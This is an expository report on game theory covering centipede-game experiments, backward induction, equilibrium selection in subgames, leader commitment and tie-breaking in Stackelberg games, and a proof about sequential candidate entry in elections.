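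Neither reading of a surprise is convincing in every case. A single deviation is plausible as a slip, but in a centipede game with a hundred moves, Bob would have to treat dozens of Ann's decisions to continue as separate slips and still expect her to stop next time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same doubt about frequent or systematic deviations.

Battigalli suspects that backward induction seems so natural because it resembles how a single person plans ahead. Someone planning alone can work back from their last decision because they know what they would think and want at each point. In a game with Bob, Ann does not know this about him, so she has to guess how he would interpret a move he never expected her to make.

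### What happens when people play the centipede game

People rarely stop at the first move of a centipede game. In the best-known experiment, McKelvey and Palfrey's *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992), pairs of students played for money. Each game began with a pile of 40 cents and a pile of 10 cents. On each turn, a player could take the larger pile and leave the other player the smaller one, or pass, which doubled both piles and gave the other player the same choice. Some games had four moves and others six, and in one session the amounts were four times as large. Each student played nine or ten games, each with a new partner. The table gives the percentage of games that ended at each move.

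| Game ended | Four moves | Four moves, higher stakes | Six moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | 7 | 15 | 1 |
| Move 2 | 36 | 37 | 6 |
| Move 3 | 37 | 32 | 20 |
| Move 4 | 15 | 11 | 38 |
| Move 5 | – | – | 25 |
| Move 6 | – | – | 8 |
| Nobody took the pile | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The first player took the pile at once, as backward induction predicts, in only 37 of the 662 games. Both players passed every time in 23 games.

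The students may have been able to reason backwards and still passed, because they cared about the other player's payoff or were unsure whether the other player would take the pile. In the four-move game, a first player who passes gets 20 cents if the second player takes at once, and can take $1.60 if the second player passes. Passing therefore earns more on average than taking 40 cents immediately if the second player passes more than one time in seven. In the experiment, second players passed about six times in ten, so a student who cared only about money and had an accurate idea of the other students would have passed at the first move.

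Doubt about what the other player will do cannot explain passing at the last move, because no one moves afterwards. In the four-move game, the second player can take $3.20 at that point, or pass and get $1.60 while the other player gets $6.40. In the version with ordinary stakes, about a quarter of the players who reached this move passed. They were either generous or mistaken. McKelvey and Palfrey explained their data fairly well with a model in which about 5% of players are altruists who always pass. A few altruists can affect everyone else's play, because a selfish player has reason to pass early if the other player may be an altruist, or may think the selfish player is one.

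### Reasoning, generosity and doubt

Some experimenters have tried to isolate these causes. Johnson, Camerer, Sen and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, used a bargaining game in which two players divide $5. If the second player rejects the first player's offer, the amount shrinks to $2.50 and the second player makes an offer. If the first player rejects that, the amount shrinks to $1.25 and the first player makes a final offer. If both care only about money, the first player could keep almost all of the $1.25 in the last round. The second player would therefore have to offer about $1.25 in the middle round, and would keep about $1.25. The first player should open by offering about $1.25 of the $5.

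The average opening offer was $2.11. The experimenters hid the amounts behind boxes on a computer screen. A box opened when a player moved the cursor over it, so the experimenters could see what each player looked at and for how long. Players spent most of their time on the first amount, and in 10 to 20% of trials they skipped one of the later amounts, so they could not have worked backwards from it.

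The experimenters then replaced the human opponents with computers that played to maximize their own earnings, and told the players so. This removed any reason to be generous and much of the doubt about the opponent. The average offer fell to $1.84, and then to $1.22 after a short lesson in backward induction. Most of the gap closed only when people learned to reason backwards, although generosity or doubt also seems to have contributed.

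Chess players should find that kind of reasoning easier. In *Field Centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) ran a centipede game at chess tournaments, and 69% of the players, including all the grandmasters, stopped at the first move. In a laboratory version, only about 3% of games between students ended at the first move, but about 30% did when a student moved first against a chess player. These students had no special training in looking ahead, but they stopped sooner against an opponent they expected to stop.

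In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2011) got a very different result with chess players. Hardly any stopped at the first move, and none of the sixteen grandmasters did. The same people also played Race to 100, which tests backward reasoning and leaves little room for generosity or trust. Two players take turns adding a number to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. If they can add any number from 1 to 9, a player who brings the total to 90 is sure to win, because the opponent must then bring it to between 91 and 99, and the player can reach 100 on the next turn. The same applies to 80, 70 and so on down to 10, so the second player can always win. If they can add any number from 1 to 10, the key totals are 89, 78 and so on down to 1, so the first player can always win by starting with 1.

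Many of the chess players solved Race to 100, but Levitt and colleagues found no systematic link between doing well at it and stopping early in the centipede game. Continuing is therefore poor evidence that someone cannot reason backwards. The two studies of chess players found different rates of stopping among experts. The ability to look ahead can't explain the difference, since both studies tested players who were skilled at it.

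Concern for others seems to matter less than the early model with altruists suggested. García-Pola, Iriberri and Kovářík (2020), in *Non-equilibrium play in centipede games*, had people play many centipede games with payoffs chosen so that rival explanations would predict different choices. No single explanation fitted everyone, but two accounted for most of the choices that departed from equilibrium. One is level-k thinking, in which some people expect the other player to choose at random, some expect the other player to reason that way, and so on for a few steps. The other is quantal response equilibrium, in which people make mistakes, but less often when they would lose more by them, and allow for the mistakes of others. Explanations based on preferences, such as altruism, added very little. In both level-k thinking and quantal response equilibrium, a player may continue because the other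 player might not stop, a possibility that common knowledge of rationality excludes.

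## Subgames with several equilibria and the leader choices they support

Players who are certain of one another's rationality may still be unable to predict how a game will continue, because a subgame can have several equilibria. In games with perfect information, this happens only if some player is indifferent between outcomes, but when players move simultaneously, it can happen even if nobody is ever indifferent.

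The standard example is the battle of the sexes. Ann and Bob want to go to a concert together, but Ann prefers Bach and Bob prefers Stravinsky. They choose at the same time, with these payoffs:

| | Bob: Bach | Bob: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Bach** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Both players choosing Bach is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing Stravinsky. In either one, a player who switched alone would get 0. A slight change in the payoffs can break a tie, but it would not remove either equilibrium.

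If Ann can first choose between playing this game and staying out for a guaranteed payoff of 2, the game becomes the battle of the sexes with an outside option. This is Battigalli's game, mentioned earlier. Both first moves are subgame perfect, since Ann goes in if she expects Bach and stays out if she expects Stravinsky. Bob may infer from Ann's going in which concert she has in mind, but subgame perfection does not take such inferences into account.

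### Going through the cases

To find all the subgame perfect equilibria of a two-stage game, Battigalli extends backward induction into a case-by-case procedure:

1. List the equilibria of every second-stage subgame.
2. Pick one equilibrium for each subgame. The result is a continuation profile, which describes what would follow every possible first stage, including those that will not occur.
3. Replace each subgame with the payoffs of its chosen equilibrium, and find the equilibria of the one-stage game that remains. Each of them, together with the continuation profile, is a subgame perfect equilibrium of the whole game.
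4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other continuation profile.

Let *E*(*a*) be the set of equilibria of the subgame that follows the first-stage outcome *a*. A continuation profile *c* selects one equilibrium *c*(*a*) from *E*(*a*) for each *a* that is followed by a subgame. In the reduced first stage, player *i* gets *u*ᵢ(*a*, *c*(*a*)) if play continues after *a*, and *u*ᵢ(*a*) if the game ends there.

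The number of continuation profiles is the product of the numbers of equilibria in the subgames. The game with the outside option has one subgame with two pure equilibria, so it has two profiles. Ten subgames with three equilibria each would give 3¹⁰ = 59,049. For longer games, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Subgame-Perfect Nash Equilibrium* repeats these steps from the last subgames back to the start.

A continuation profile does not always lead to a pure equilibrium of the whole game. In another of Battigalli's games, Ann and Bob move simultaneously in the first stage, and the game ends there unless they choose Down and Right.

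| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Up** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Ann: Down** | 1, 2 | second stage |

The second stage has two pure equilibria, with payoffs (2, 1) and (½, 2). If the players expect (2, 1), the first stage resembles Matching Pennies and has no pure equilibrium. If they expect (½, 2), Ann does better with Up whatever Bob does, and Bob responds with Right. The game therefore has only one pure subgame perfect equilibrium, in which play ends after Up and Right. Ann does not switch to Down because she would then get ½ instead of 1.

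If the players can randomise, the first continuation profile also leads to an equilibrium, in which each player chooses each first-stage action with probability ½. The second stage also has a randomised equilibrium, worth 2/5 to Ann and 2/3 to Bob, which gives a third continuation profile. Ann again prefers Up, so this profile also leads to Up and Right.

Every finite game of this kind has a subgame perfect equilibrium in randomised strategies, because each second-stage subgame has at least one randomised equilibrium, and so does the reduced first stage, whichever continuation profile one picks. A pure subgame perfect equilibrium requires a pure equilibrium in every subgame. If one of Ann's choices leads to Matching Pennies, which has no pure equilibrium, then the whole game has no pure subgame perfect equilibrium, even if she would never make that choice.

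Randomised equilibria also add to the number of cases. Battigalli notes that almost all finite games have an odd number of equilibria, counting randomised ones, so a subgame with two pure equilibria usually has a third. In the randomised equilibrium of the battle of the sexes, Ann chooses Bach with probability ¾ and Bob chooses it with probability ¼. They end up at different concerts five times in eight, and each gets an average payoff of ¾.

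### Which first moves can be optimal

When one player makes the first move alone, there is a shortcut. Call a leader's choice supportable if it is optimal under at least one continuation profile made of equilibria. Let *V*(*a*) be the set of payoffs the leader could get in the equilibria of the subgame after choice *a*. If *a* ends the game, *V*(*a*) contains a single payoff. The choice *a* is supportable exactly when

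max *V*(*a*) ≥ the largest min *V*(*b*) over all choices *b*.

The condition is necessary. Suppose *a* is optimal under some continuation profile, which gives the leader *v*(*a*) after *a* and *v*(*b*) after any other choice *b*. Then max *V*(*a*) ≥ *v*(*a*) ≥ *v*(*b*) ≥ min *V*(*b*), so the condition holds. The condition is also sufficient. If it holds, *a* is optimal under the profile that selects the leader's best equilibrium after *a* and the leader's worst equilibrium after every other choice. These selections cannot conflict, because each choice leads to a separate subgame.

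A choice is thus supportable if it is optimal for a leader who expects the best equilibrium for her to follow it and the worst to follow any other choice. The right-hand side of the condition is the payoff the leader can guarantee herself. If she makes the choice whose worst equilibrium payoff is highest, she gets at least this much whichever equilibrium follows, so no subgame perfect equilibrium can give her less.

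Suppose the leader has four choices, with

*V*(A) = {5, 1}, *V*(B) = {4, 2}, *V*(C) = {3}, *V*(D) = {2, 0},

and one equilibrium for each payoff. There are 2 × 2 × 1 × 2 = 8 continuation profiles.

| Payoff after A | after B | after C | after D | Leader's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | A |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | A |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | B |
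| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | B |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | C |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | C |

Four profiles lead to A, two to B, two to C and none to D. The test also shows, without the table, that A, B and C can be supported and D cannot. The worst payoffs after A, B, C and D are 1, 2, 3 and 0, so the guarantee is 3. The best payoffs after A, B and C are 5, 4 and 3, which are all at least 3, but the best payoff after D is only 2.

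These counts are not probabilities, so they don't show that A is the right choice half the time. The second equilibrium in the subgame after D doubles every count in the table, even though the leader never chooses D. The counts also don't reflect how likely the players are to coordinate on each equilibrium.

In the battle of the sexes with an outside option, *V*(In) = {3, 1, ¾} and *V*(Out) = {2}. The guarantee is 2, and both choices are supportable. If the payoff from staying out were above 3, Ann would have to stay out, and if it were below ¾, she would have to go in. Between those values, her choice depends on which equilibrium she expects in the subgame.

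Several choices can be supportable even when the players agree on the best outcome, unlike Ann and Bob, who disagree about which concert is better. In an exercise from the MIT chapter, one player can end the game with 2½ for each player or continue to a simultaneous-move subgame. The subgame has one equilibrium worth 3 to each player and two worth 2 to each. Everyone would like to continue and get 3, but stopping is optimal if the player making the choice expects an equilibrium worth 2.

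Equivalently, a choice is unsupportable if its best payoff is lower than the worst payoff of some other choice. *Sequential games and nondeterministic selection functions* (Bolt, Hedges and Zahn, 2018) calls this strict dominance between sets of payoffs. It studies a form of backward induction that keeps every choice a player could justify by some plausible hypothesis about later play. In the example, this method keeps A, B and C, together with everything that could follow them, including A followed by the equilibrium worth 1. A leader who hoped for 5 might well end up there, but that outcome is not subgame perfect, because in equilibrium the leader's expectation is correct. The only subgame perfect outcomes are A with 5, B with 4 and C with 3.

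Bolt and colleagues proved that no rule for the first player makes this kind of procedure return exactly the subgame perfect plays in every game, unless the rule ignores payoffs altogether. For games with perfect information, *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) gives a procedure that avoids the problem by tracking outcomes as well as actions. At each node, the procedure keeps only the later equilibrium outcomes that give the mover at least the guarantee, and passes them back to the previous player.

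A similar threshold applies in games that never end. *The Weak Negotiation Function* (Brice, 2026) describes a method that assigns to each point in the game the lowest payoff that the player moving there would accept. At first, players accept any payoff. Each round then raises every threshold to the payoff the mover could secure if the other players tried to hold it down in ways compatible with their own current thresholds. In a broad class of games, the thresholds approach a limit, and the subgame perfect plays are exactly those in which every player always gets at least the limiting threshold.

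The sequential duopoly from the start of the report shows how this works. In the first round, Bob may punish Ann in any way he can, so the most she can secure is 1, by choosing Down. Bob can secure 1 after Up and 3 after Down. The outcomes (3, 1) and (1, 3) give both players at least what they can secure, and these are the two Nash equilibrium outcomes. In the second round, Bob can no longer threaten to answer Up with Right, because Right would give him 0 and he now requires at least 1. Ann can therefore secure 3, and only (3, 1) remains.

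### Hoping for the best equilibrium

The test identifies the choices that could be optimal, but the leader still has to choose one. Many models of a leader with several followers assume that the followers will play whichever equilibrium is best for the leader. In the four-choice example, the leader would then choose A and expect 5.

Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, call it wishful thinking to assume that the followers will play the leader's favourite equilibrium. Another equilibrium may be better for all the followers, so the leader has little reason to count on its favourite. The assumption is easier to defend with a single follower, because all of that follower's best replies give it the same payoff.

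Li and colleagues instead study a leader who prepares for the worst equilibrium. In the example, this leader chooses C and is sure of 3, whereas choosing A could yield 1. But the cautious leader gives up the chance of 4 or 5, which would be a mistake if there were good reason to expect one of the better equilibria. Li and colleagues agree that a leader who can predict the followers' equilibrium should use that prediction.

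Even the cautious leader's guarantee of 3 depends on the followers playing an exact equilibrium. Followers who settle for almost optimal replies may have more ways to play, some of them worse for the leader. Li and colleagues point out that the leader's guaranteed value can be lower than the exact calculation gives, even when the followers are allowed only vanishingly small errors.

### When a chance to commit leaves the leader worse off

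*The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024) shows that a leader does not always benefit from being able to rule out some actions in advance. In the paper's model, the leader first picks one set of actions from a fixed list, called the commitment structure, and the follower sees which set was picked. The two then act simultaneously, with the leader restricted to that set. The leader can commit fully if every set on the list contains a single action, as in the Stackelberg model of duopoly, and cannot commit at all if the only set is the whole range of actions, as in the Cournot model.

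In one of their examples, a firm that produces *x* while its rival produces *y* earns

*x* − *xy* − 0.6*x*².

Without commitment, each firm produces 5/11 and earns about 0.124. Suppose the leader must choose between two sets of quantities. The middle set runs from just above 1/8 to 1/3. The outer set contains everything else, from 0 to 1/8 and from just above 1/3 to 5/3.

The subgame after the middle set has one equilibrium, in which the leader produces 1/3 and earns about 0.081. The subgame after the outer set has two. In one, both firms produce the Cournot quantity, 5/11. In the other, the follower expects the leader to produce only 1/8, and so produces about 0.73. The leader would then like to produce about 0.23, but that quantity is in the middle set. It produces 1/8, as the follower expected, because this earns about 0.0245, while any quantity above 1/3 earns less than 0.0237.

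The leader's possible payoffs are {0.081} after the middle set and {0.124, 0.024} after the outer set. Both choices are supportable. A leader who fears the equilibrium with the 0.024 payoff picks the middle set and earns about a third less than it would with no chance to commit. If the list also included the whole range, the leader could decline to commit and be sure of 0.124, so choosing the middle set would no longer be supportable.

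This example depends on the gap in the outer set, which removes the moderate quantities the leader would otherwise switch to. Bizzotto and colleagues proved that if the list divides the range into intervals without gaps or overlaps, the leader always gets at least the lowest Cournot payoff. With gaps, the leader in this duopoly can earn as little as 0.064, about half the Cournot profit. In that case the follower threatens to respond as if the leader would produce nothing.

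Overlapping intervals can cause the same problem. In a second example, two firms with complementary production choose where to build on a line from 0 to 1. Suppose the leader can commit to a location between 0 and ¾ or to one between ¼ and 1. Both intervals contain the midpoint, and each subgame has an equilibrium in which both firms build there and the leader gets ½. But after the first interval there is also an equilibrium in which the leader builds at ¾, the follower builds at 1 and the leader gets about 0.34. The second interval has a mirror-image equilibrium, with the leader at ¼ and the follower at 0. A leader who expects these equilibria gets about 0.34 with either interval.

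All this depends on which equilibrium the firms play after each commitment. If they always played the one best for the leader, the leader would get at least its highest Cournot payoff, whatever the commitment structure.

### An election with twelve potential candidates

Listing every continuation profile in a long game may be impractical, but one well-chosen profile can prove that an unexpected outcome is possible. Dagaev (2026) used this approach in *Sequential Candidate Entry* to refute a conjecture that Osborne and Amoz Kats made in the mid-1980s.

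The conjecture concerns an election in which politicians decide one after another whether to stand, and at what position between 0 and 1. Each sees all earlier decisions. Every citizen votes for the nearest candidate, and candidates at the same position split its votes equally. If *r* candidates tie for the most votes, each gets 1/*r*. Losing candidates get −1, and politicians who stay out get 0. Osborne and Kats conjectured that there is only one subgame perfect outcome: the first and last politicians stand at the median voter's position, and all the others stay out.

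The politicians who move between the first and the last might stay out because a later entrant could beat them. Suppose voters are spread evenly and two candidates share the middle. A later politician can stand just to one side and take almost half the votes, leaving the other two with about a quarter each. The last politician can safely join the first in the middle because nobody moves afterwards. Osborne explains in *A conjecture about the subgame perfect equilibria* (University of Toronto) that an exhaustive analysis proves the conjecture for two, three and four politicians. For larger numbers, he could not prove even that the predicted outcome was subgame perfect.

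The game has perfect information, so any additional equilibria must come from ties. Osborne (2024), in *Sequential entry into electoral competition when the possibility of ties is limited*, proved a version of the conjecture in which only candidates at the same position can tie. A counterexample to the original conjecture would therefore need ties between candidates at different positions. De Vries's master's thesis, *Duverger's (f)law* (2015), had proposed a counterexample with twelve politicians, the first two at 1/2 and 1/10. The argument was incomplete, and Osborne and others, working with de Vries, could neither confirm nor refute it.

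Dagaev kept these two opening moves and supplied a proof. For every possible move by the third politician, Dagaev chose an equilibrium of the subgame among the remaining nine. The choices meet two conditions:

- If the third politician stands at 9/10, the mirror image of 1/10, the second and third both win and get the same payoff, which is at least 1/10.
- After any other move that gives the third politician more than 1/10, the second also wins and gets the same payoff as the third.

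The third politician will then either choose 9/10 or find something better. Either way, the second gets at least 1/10 by standing at 1/10, compared with 0 for staying out. So if the first politician stands at the median, the second will enter, although the conjecture requires the second to stay out. If the first does anything else, play has already departed from the conjecture.

Most of the proof concerns the second condition. For many positions of the third politician, Dagaev showed that no equilibrium gives the third politician more than 1/10 while the second loses. For others, including those between 7/10 and 4/5, Dagaev showed only that some equilibrium avoids this outcome, and selected one. The selections for different positions cannot conflict, but the equilibrium selected at each position has to avoid every harmful outcome. At 4/5, for example, it has to avoid two kinds.

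Dagaev developed the argument with help from OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra and also formalized the theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The result disproves the claim that the outcome is unique for every number of politicians. The proof shows that a different equilibrium exists, but it does not give the full course of the election. The first two politicians need not stand at 1/2 and 1/10 in that equilibrium.

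The outcome that Osborne and Kats predicted may also be subgame perfect with twelve politicians, and the outcome would then depend on which equilibrium the politicians expected. Nobody knows whether a counterexample exists with fewer than twelve. Larger numbers would need a new argument, because each additional politician can respond to earlier moves. An electorate that is not evenly spread would also need one, because the construction relies on exact ties that a small change in the distribution of voters could break.

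## Followers who are indifferent between replies

The unexpected equilibrium in the twelve-politician election depends on exact ties. When a game has one leader and one follower, the leader can often break a tie by changing her choice slightly. This ability can determine how an indifferent follower replies in equilibrium.

### An offer of nothing

In the ultimatum game, Ann proposes how to divide $10 and Bob accepts or rejects. If he rejects, neither gets anything. Suppose Ann can offer any amount, including fractions of a cent, and both care only about money. Bob then accepts every positive offer, but he is indifferent if she offers him nothing.

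Von Stengel and Zamir (2004) use this game in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* to show that equilibrium can determine what an indifferent player does. If Bob accepts an offer of zero, Ann offers zero and keeps the $10. If he rejects it, she has to offer a positive amount, but as Osborne points out, half of any such offer would be better, so no offer is optimal. The same is true if he rejects zero only some of the time, with probability *q*, because Ann gets 10(1 − *q*) on average by offering zero and more by offering any positive amount below 10*q*. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, therefore, she offers zero and he accepts.

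If Ann must offer a whole number of cents, there is also an equilibrium in which Bob rejects an offer of zero and Ann offers one cent, so how Bob breaks the tie changes her offer by only one cent.

Real responders turn down much more than that. Osborne describes the first experiment, with 42 economics students in Cologne in the late 1970s. Proposers demanded 65% of the money on average, and 69% when they played again a week later. Responders rejected almost a fifth of the offers, including one of 3 marks out of 7. Someone who turns down 3 marks is not breaking a tie, but cares about more than the money or is following a habit that is useful in repeated dealings.

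### Inspecting one time in ten

In von Stengel and Zamir's inspection game, an agency decides whether to inspect a firm, and the firm decides whether to comply or cheat. The agency's payoff is listed first.

| | Firm complies | Firm cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Agency does not inspect** | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| **Agency inspects** | −1, 0 | −6, −90 |

If the agency and the firm choose at the same time, both randomise in the only equilibrium. The agency inspects with probability 1/10 and the firm cheats with probability 1/5. The agency then gets −2 on average whether it inspects or not.

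Now suppose the agency can commit to inspecting with probability *p*. The firm learns *p* before it chooses, but not whether the inspectors will come. Cheating gives the firm 10(1 − *p*) − 90*p* = 10 − 100*p*, and complying gives it 0. If *p* is above 1/10, the firm complies, and the agency gets −*p*. If *p* is below 1/10, the firm cheats, and the agency gets −10 + 4*p*, which is less than −9.6. At exactly 1/10, the firm is indifferent.

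In equilibrium the agency inspects with probability 1/10, the firm complies, and the agency gets −0.1. The agency inspects exactly as often as it did without commitment, so the whole improvement from −2 comes from the firm's reply. The tie works as it does in the ultimatum game. If the firm cheated with any positive probability when the agency inspected with probability 1/10, the agency would want to inspect slightly more often, but it would have no best choice because there is no smallest number above 1/10.

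### The best reply for the leader, or the worst

Models of commitment usually deal with ties by convention. Write *x* for the leader's commitment, which may be randomised, and *BR*(*x*) for the set of the follower's best replies to it. The optimistic convention assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, so the leader gets

*H* = max over *x* of [ max over *y* in *BR*(*x*) of *u*_L(*x*, *y*) ].

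A commitment and reply that achieve this form a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. The pessimistic convention assumes that the follower breaks ties against the leader:

*L* = sup over *x* of [ min over *y* in *BR*(*x*) of *u*_L(*x*, *y*) ].

A commitment that achieves *L* with the worst reply gives a weak Stackelberg equilibrium. The formula uses a supremum, the lowest number that the leader's payoff cannot exceed, because the payoff may have no maximum. In the inspection game, *H* and *L* are both −0.1. A pessimistic agency can get as close to −0.1 as it likes by inspecting slightly more than one time in ten, but it cannot reach −0.1, so the game has no weak Stackelberg equilibrium.

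The two values are equal here because complying is an inducible reply, meaning that the leader can make it strictly best for the follower by changing the commitment slightly. Using the optimistic convention to forecast the leader's payoff is then almost harmless, since she can get nearly the same payoff without relying on a tie.

Von Stengel and Zamir also give a game in which the favourable reply is not inducible. The leader chooses T, B or a mixture, and the follower chooses *l* or *r*. After T, the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets 9 from *l* and 0 from *r*. If the leader puts any probability on B, the follower strictly prefers *r*. The leader gets 5 from B followed by *r*.

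If the leader chooses B with probability *p* > 0, she gets 5*p*, so her best option other than T is to choose B for certain and get 5. If she chooses T and the follower plays *r* with probability *q*, she gets 9(1 − *q*), so T is optimal if *q* is at most 4/9 and B is optimal if *q* is at least 4/9. The leader's equilibrium payoffs therefore take every value from 5 to 9. No change to her commitment would make *l* strictly best for the follower, but a small payment to the follower for choosing *l* would.

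### The range of equilibrium payoffs

Von Stengel and Zamir proved that in any finite game with one leader and one follower, where the leader can commit to any mixture of her actions, her subgame perfect equilibrium payoffs form the interval [*L*, *H*]. Every equilibrium payoff lies in this interval because the leader can secure a payoff as close to *L* as she likes and can never get more than *H*.

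For the converse, take any number *v* in the interval, and let *x*\* be a commitment that gives the leader *H* if the follower replies in her favour. Among the follower's best replies to *x*\*, the one that is worst for the leader gives her at most *L*, by the definition of *L*. The follower can mix that reply with the favourable one to give her exactly *v*. If the follower answers every other commitment with the best reply that is worst for the leader, none of them gives her more than *L*, so *x*\* is optimal, as in the earlier test for supportable choices.

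In generic games the interval shrinks to a point. A game is generic if its payoffs contain no exact coincidences, which is true with probability 1 for payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Any reply that is best for some commitment is then strictly best for a range of commitments, so the leader can induce it by moving slightly into that range. The game with T and B is not generic, because the follower's payoffs from *l* and *r* after T are equal. The leader would get 9 if the follower's payoff from *l* after T were slightly higher, and 5 if it were slightly lower.

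Being able to commit to any mixed strategy is also good for the leader in a two-player game. The lower end of the interval is at least her lowest Nash equilibrium payoff in the simultaneous game, and the upper end is at least her highest. The upper end is also at least as high as her payoff in any correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player.

Some writers avoid choosing a convention. *Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium* (Marchesi, Farina and colleagues, 2018) defines a Stackelberg equilibrium as a commitment that is optimal under some tie-breaking rule. One reason for this broad definition is a proof, cited in the paper, about players who make mistakes with small probabilities. As those probabilities shrink to zero, the equilibria reached in the limit are always Stackelberg equilibria in the broad sense, but they may violate the optimistic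 or the pessimistic convention. The game with T and B shows how the optimistic convention can fail. If a leader who chooses T occasionally plays B by mistake, the follower strictly prefers *r*, so the leader should choose B however rare the mistakes are, even though T is optimal under the optimistic convention.

### Why randomised commitments are fragile

Equality of *H* and *L* concerns what the leader can earn and does not make the optimal commitment itself safe. For example, an agency that inspects exactly one time in ten leaves the firm indifferent. If the firm then cheats, the agency gets 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−6) = −9.6 instead of −0.1.

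Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another best reply that is worse for the leader. They prove that if payoffs are drawn at random, then with probability 1 the leader has exactly one optimal commitment under the optimistic convention, and this commitment is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable.

The possible commitments fall into regions according to which reply is best for the follower. In the inspection game, cheating is best from 0 to 1/10 and complying is best from 1/10 to 1. Within a region the follower's reply is fixed, so the leader's payoff is linear in the probabilities she chooses and reaches its maximum at a corner. The corners here are 0, 1/10 and 1. A corner that is not a pure strategy lies on the border with another region, where the follower is indifferent between two replies. Such a commitment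 could be stable only if both replies gave the leader exactly the same payoff, which has probability zero when payoffs are random. A pure commitment is stable because the follower would be indifferent only if two replies to it gave the follower exactly the same payoff, which also has probability zero.

Special games can be exceptions to this pattern. In games of pure conflict, every optimal commitment is stable, because whenever the follower is indifferent between replies, the leader is too. If the follower's payoffs are fixed and only the leader's are random, a pure optimum can be unstable too. T is an example, because the reply *r* would cut the leader's payoff from 9 to 0.

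The loss from an unfavourable reply is rarely tiny. Bulinski and colleagues fixed the follower's payoffs and drew the leader's at random between −*W* and *W*. The probability that the optimal commitment is mixed and that an unfavourable reply lowers the leader's payoff by at most Δ is then no more than a constant times Δ/*W*, where the constant depends only on how many actions the players have.

This matters for security planning, where the purpose is often to randomise. Planners have used leader-follower models, in which the defender leads and the attacker follows, to schedule checks at Los Angeles airport and patrols by the US Coast Guard. The usual remedy for a tie is for the leader to change its strategy slightly, but Bulinski and colleagues note that limits on how a defender can deploy its resources may make the necessary change impossible.

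Where the adjustment is possible, the leader can lose little by making it. If the agency inspects with probability 0.11 instead of 0.10, it gives up only 0.01, and the firm now loses 1 by cheating. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, study a leader who wants such a margin of safety. Their leader assumes that the follower may choose any reply that gives him less than δ below his best payoff, and prepares for the one worst for her. To rule out cheating, the agency must then inspect with probability 0.1 + δ/100, so it gets −0.1 − δ/100.

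Gan and colleagues proved that an optimal commitment of this kind exists for every positive δ, whereas a weak Stackelberg equilibrium may not exist. Under a mild condition, the leader's payoff approaches *H* as δ shrinks to zero. Some condition is necessary, as the game with T and B shows. The follower might answer T with *r* however small δ is, so the cautious leader chooses B and gets 5 instead of 9.

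The extra safety makes the calculation harder. A computer can quickly find a strong Stackelberg equilibrium by finding, for each of the follower's replies, the best commitment for which that reply is optimal. Gan and colleagues showed that the robust version is NP-hard even to approximate closely. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows whether such a method exists.

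Moving away from the tie may also fail if the leader wants the follower to randomise. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) gives an example in which one of two equally likely events occurs after both players have chosen. The follower has two actions, and the leader gets 1 if the action fits the event and 0 if it doesn't. Players in this model average over deliberate randomising but dislike risk from outside events. If the follower picks one action for certain, the leader faces an even chance of 1 or 0 and values it at ¼. If the follower picks each action with probability ½, the leader averages ½ whichever event occurs. But the follower will randomise only at one exact commitment and strictly prefers a single action on either side of it, so breaking the tie halves the value of the game to the leader.

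### When there are infinitely many choices

A leader with finitely many options has a best choice however the follower breaks ties. She may not have one if she chooses from a continuum, such as any amount of money to offer or any probability of inspection. For example, she has no best offer if Bob rejects an offer of zero. In a broad class of games, though, an equilibrium exists under some tie-breaking rule. In *Dynamic games with (almost) perfect information*, He and Sun (2020) survey earlier results and report that games with perfect information and no chance moves have pure subgame perfect equilibria if the payoffs and the available actions vary continuously with earlier choices.

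The tie-breaking rule is therefore something to solve for, as Simon and Zame (1990) proposed in *Discontinuous Games and Endogenous Sharing Rules*. Suppose two firms, with costs of 1 and 2, set prices at the same time, and a buyer who will pay up to 4 buys one unit from whichever charges less. If the buyer tosses a coin when the prices are equal, there is no equilibrium in which each firm sets a definite price. When both charge 2, the low-cost firm would rather charge slightly less and be sure of the sale. When the low-cost firm charges less than 2 and its rival charges 2, it would rather charge slightly more. But if the buyer always chooses the low-cost firm in a tie, both can charge 2, and neither gains by changing its price.

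A modeller would normally write a coin toss for settling ties into the rules of the game. Simon and Zame instead left open how payoffs are divided in a tie. They defined a solution as a sharing rule together with a profile of possibly randomised strategies that is a Nash equilibrium under that rule. They proved that such a solution always exists.

One buyer can carry out any sharing rule by randomising between the firms. Two followers who must coordinate may not be able to, because they randomise independently. Robson, Harris and Reny (1995), in *The Existence of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium in Continuous Games with Almost Perfect Information*, found a simple game with no subgame perfect equilibrium at all for this reason. Myerson and Reny (2014), in *Sequential Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games with Infinite Sets of Types and Actions*, state it compactly. Ann chooses a number *a* between −1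 and 1, and at the same time Bob chooses Left or Right. Carol and Dan see both choices, and then each chooses Left or Right. The payoffs are:

- Carol and Dan each get *a* from Right and −*a* from Left.
- Bob wants to match Carol. Left gives him 1 if they match and −1 if they don't, and Right gives him 2 or −2.
- Ann gets |*a*| if Bob and Carol differ and −|*a*| if they match. She also loses *a*² in every case, and a further 10 if Carol and Dan differ.

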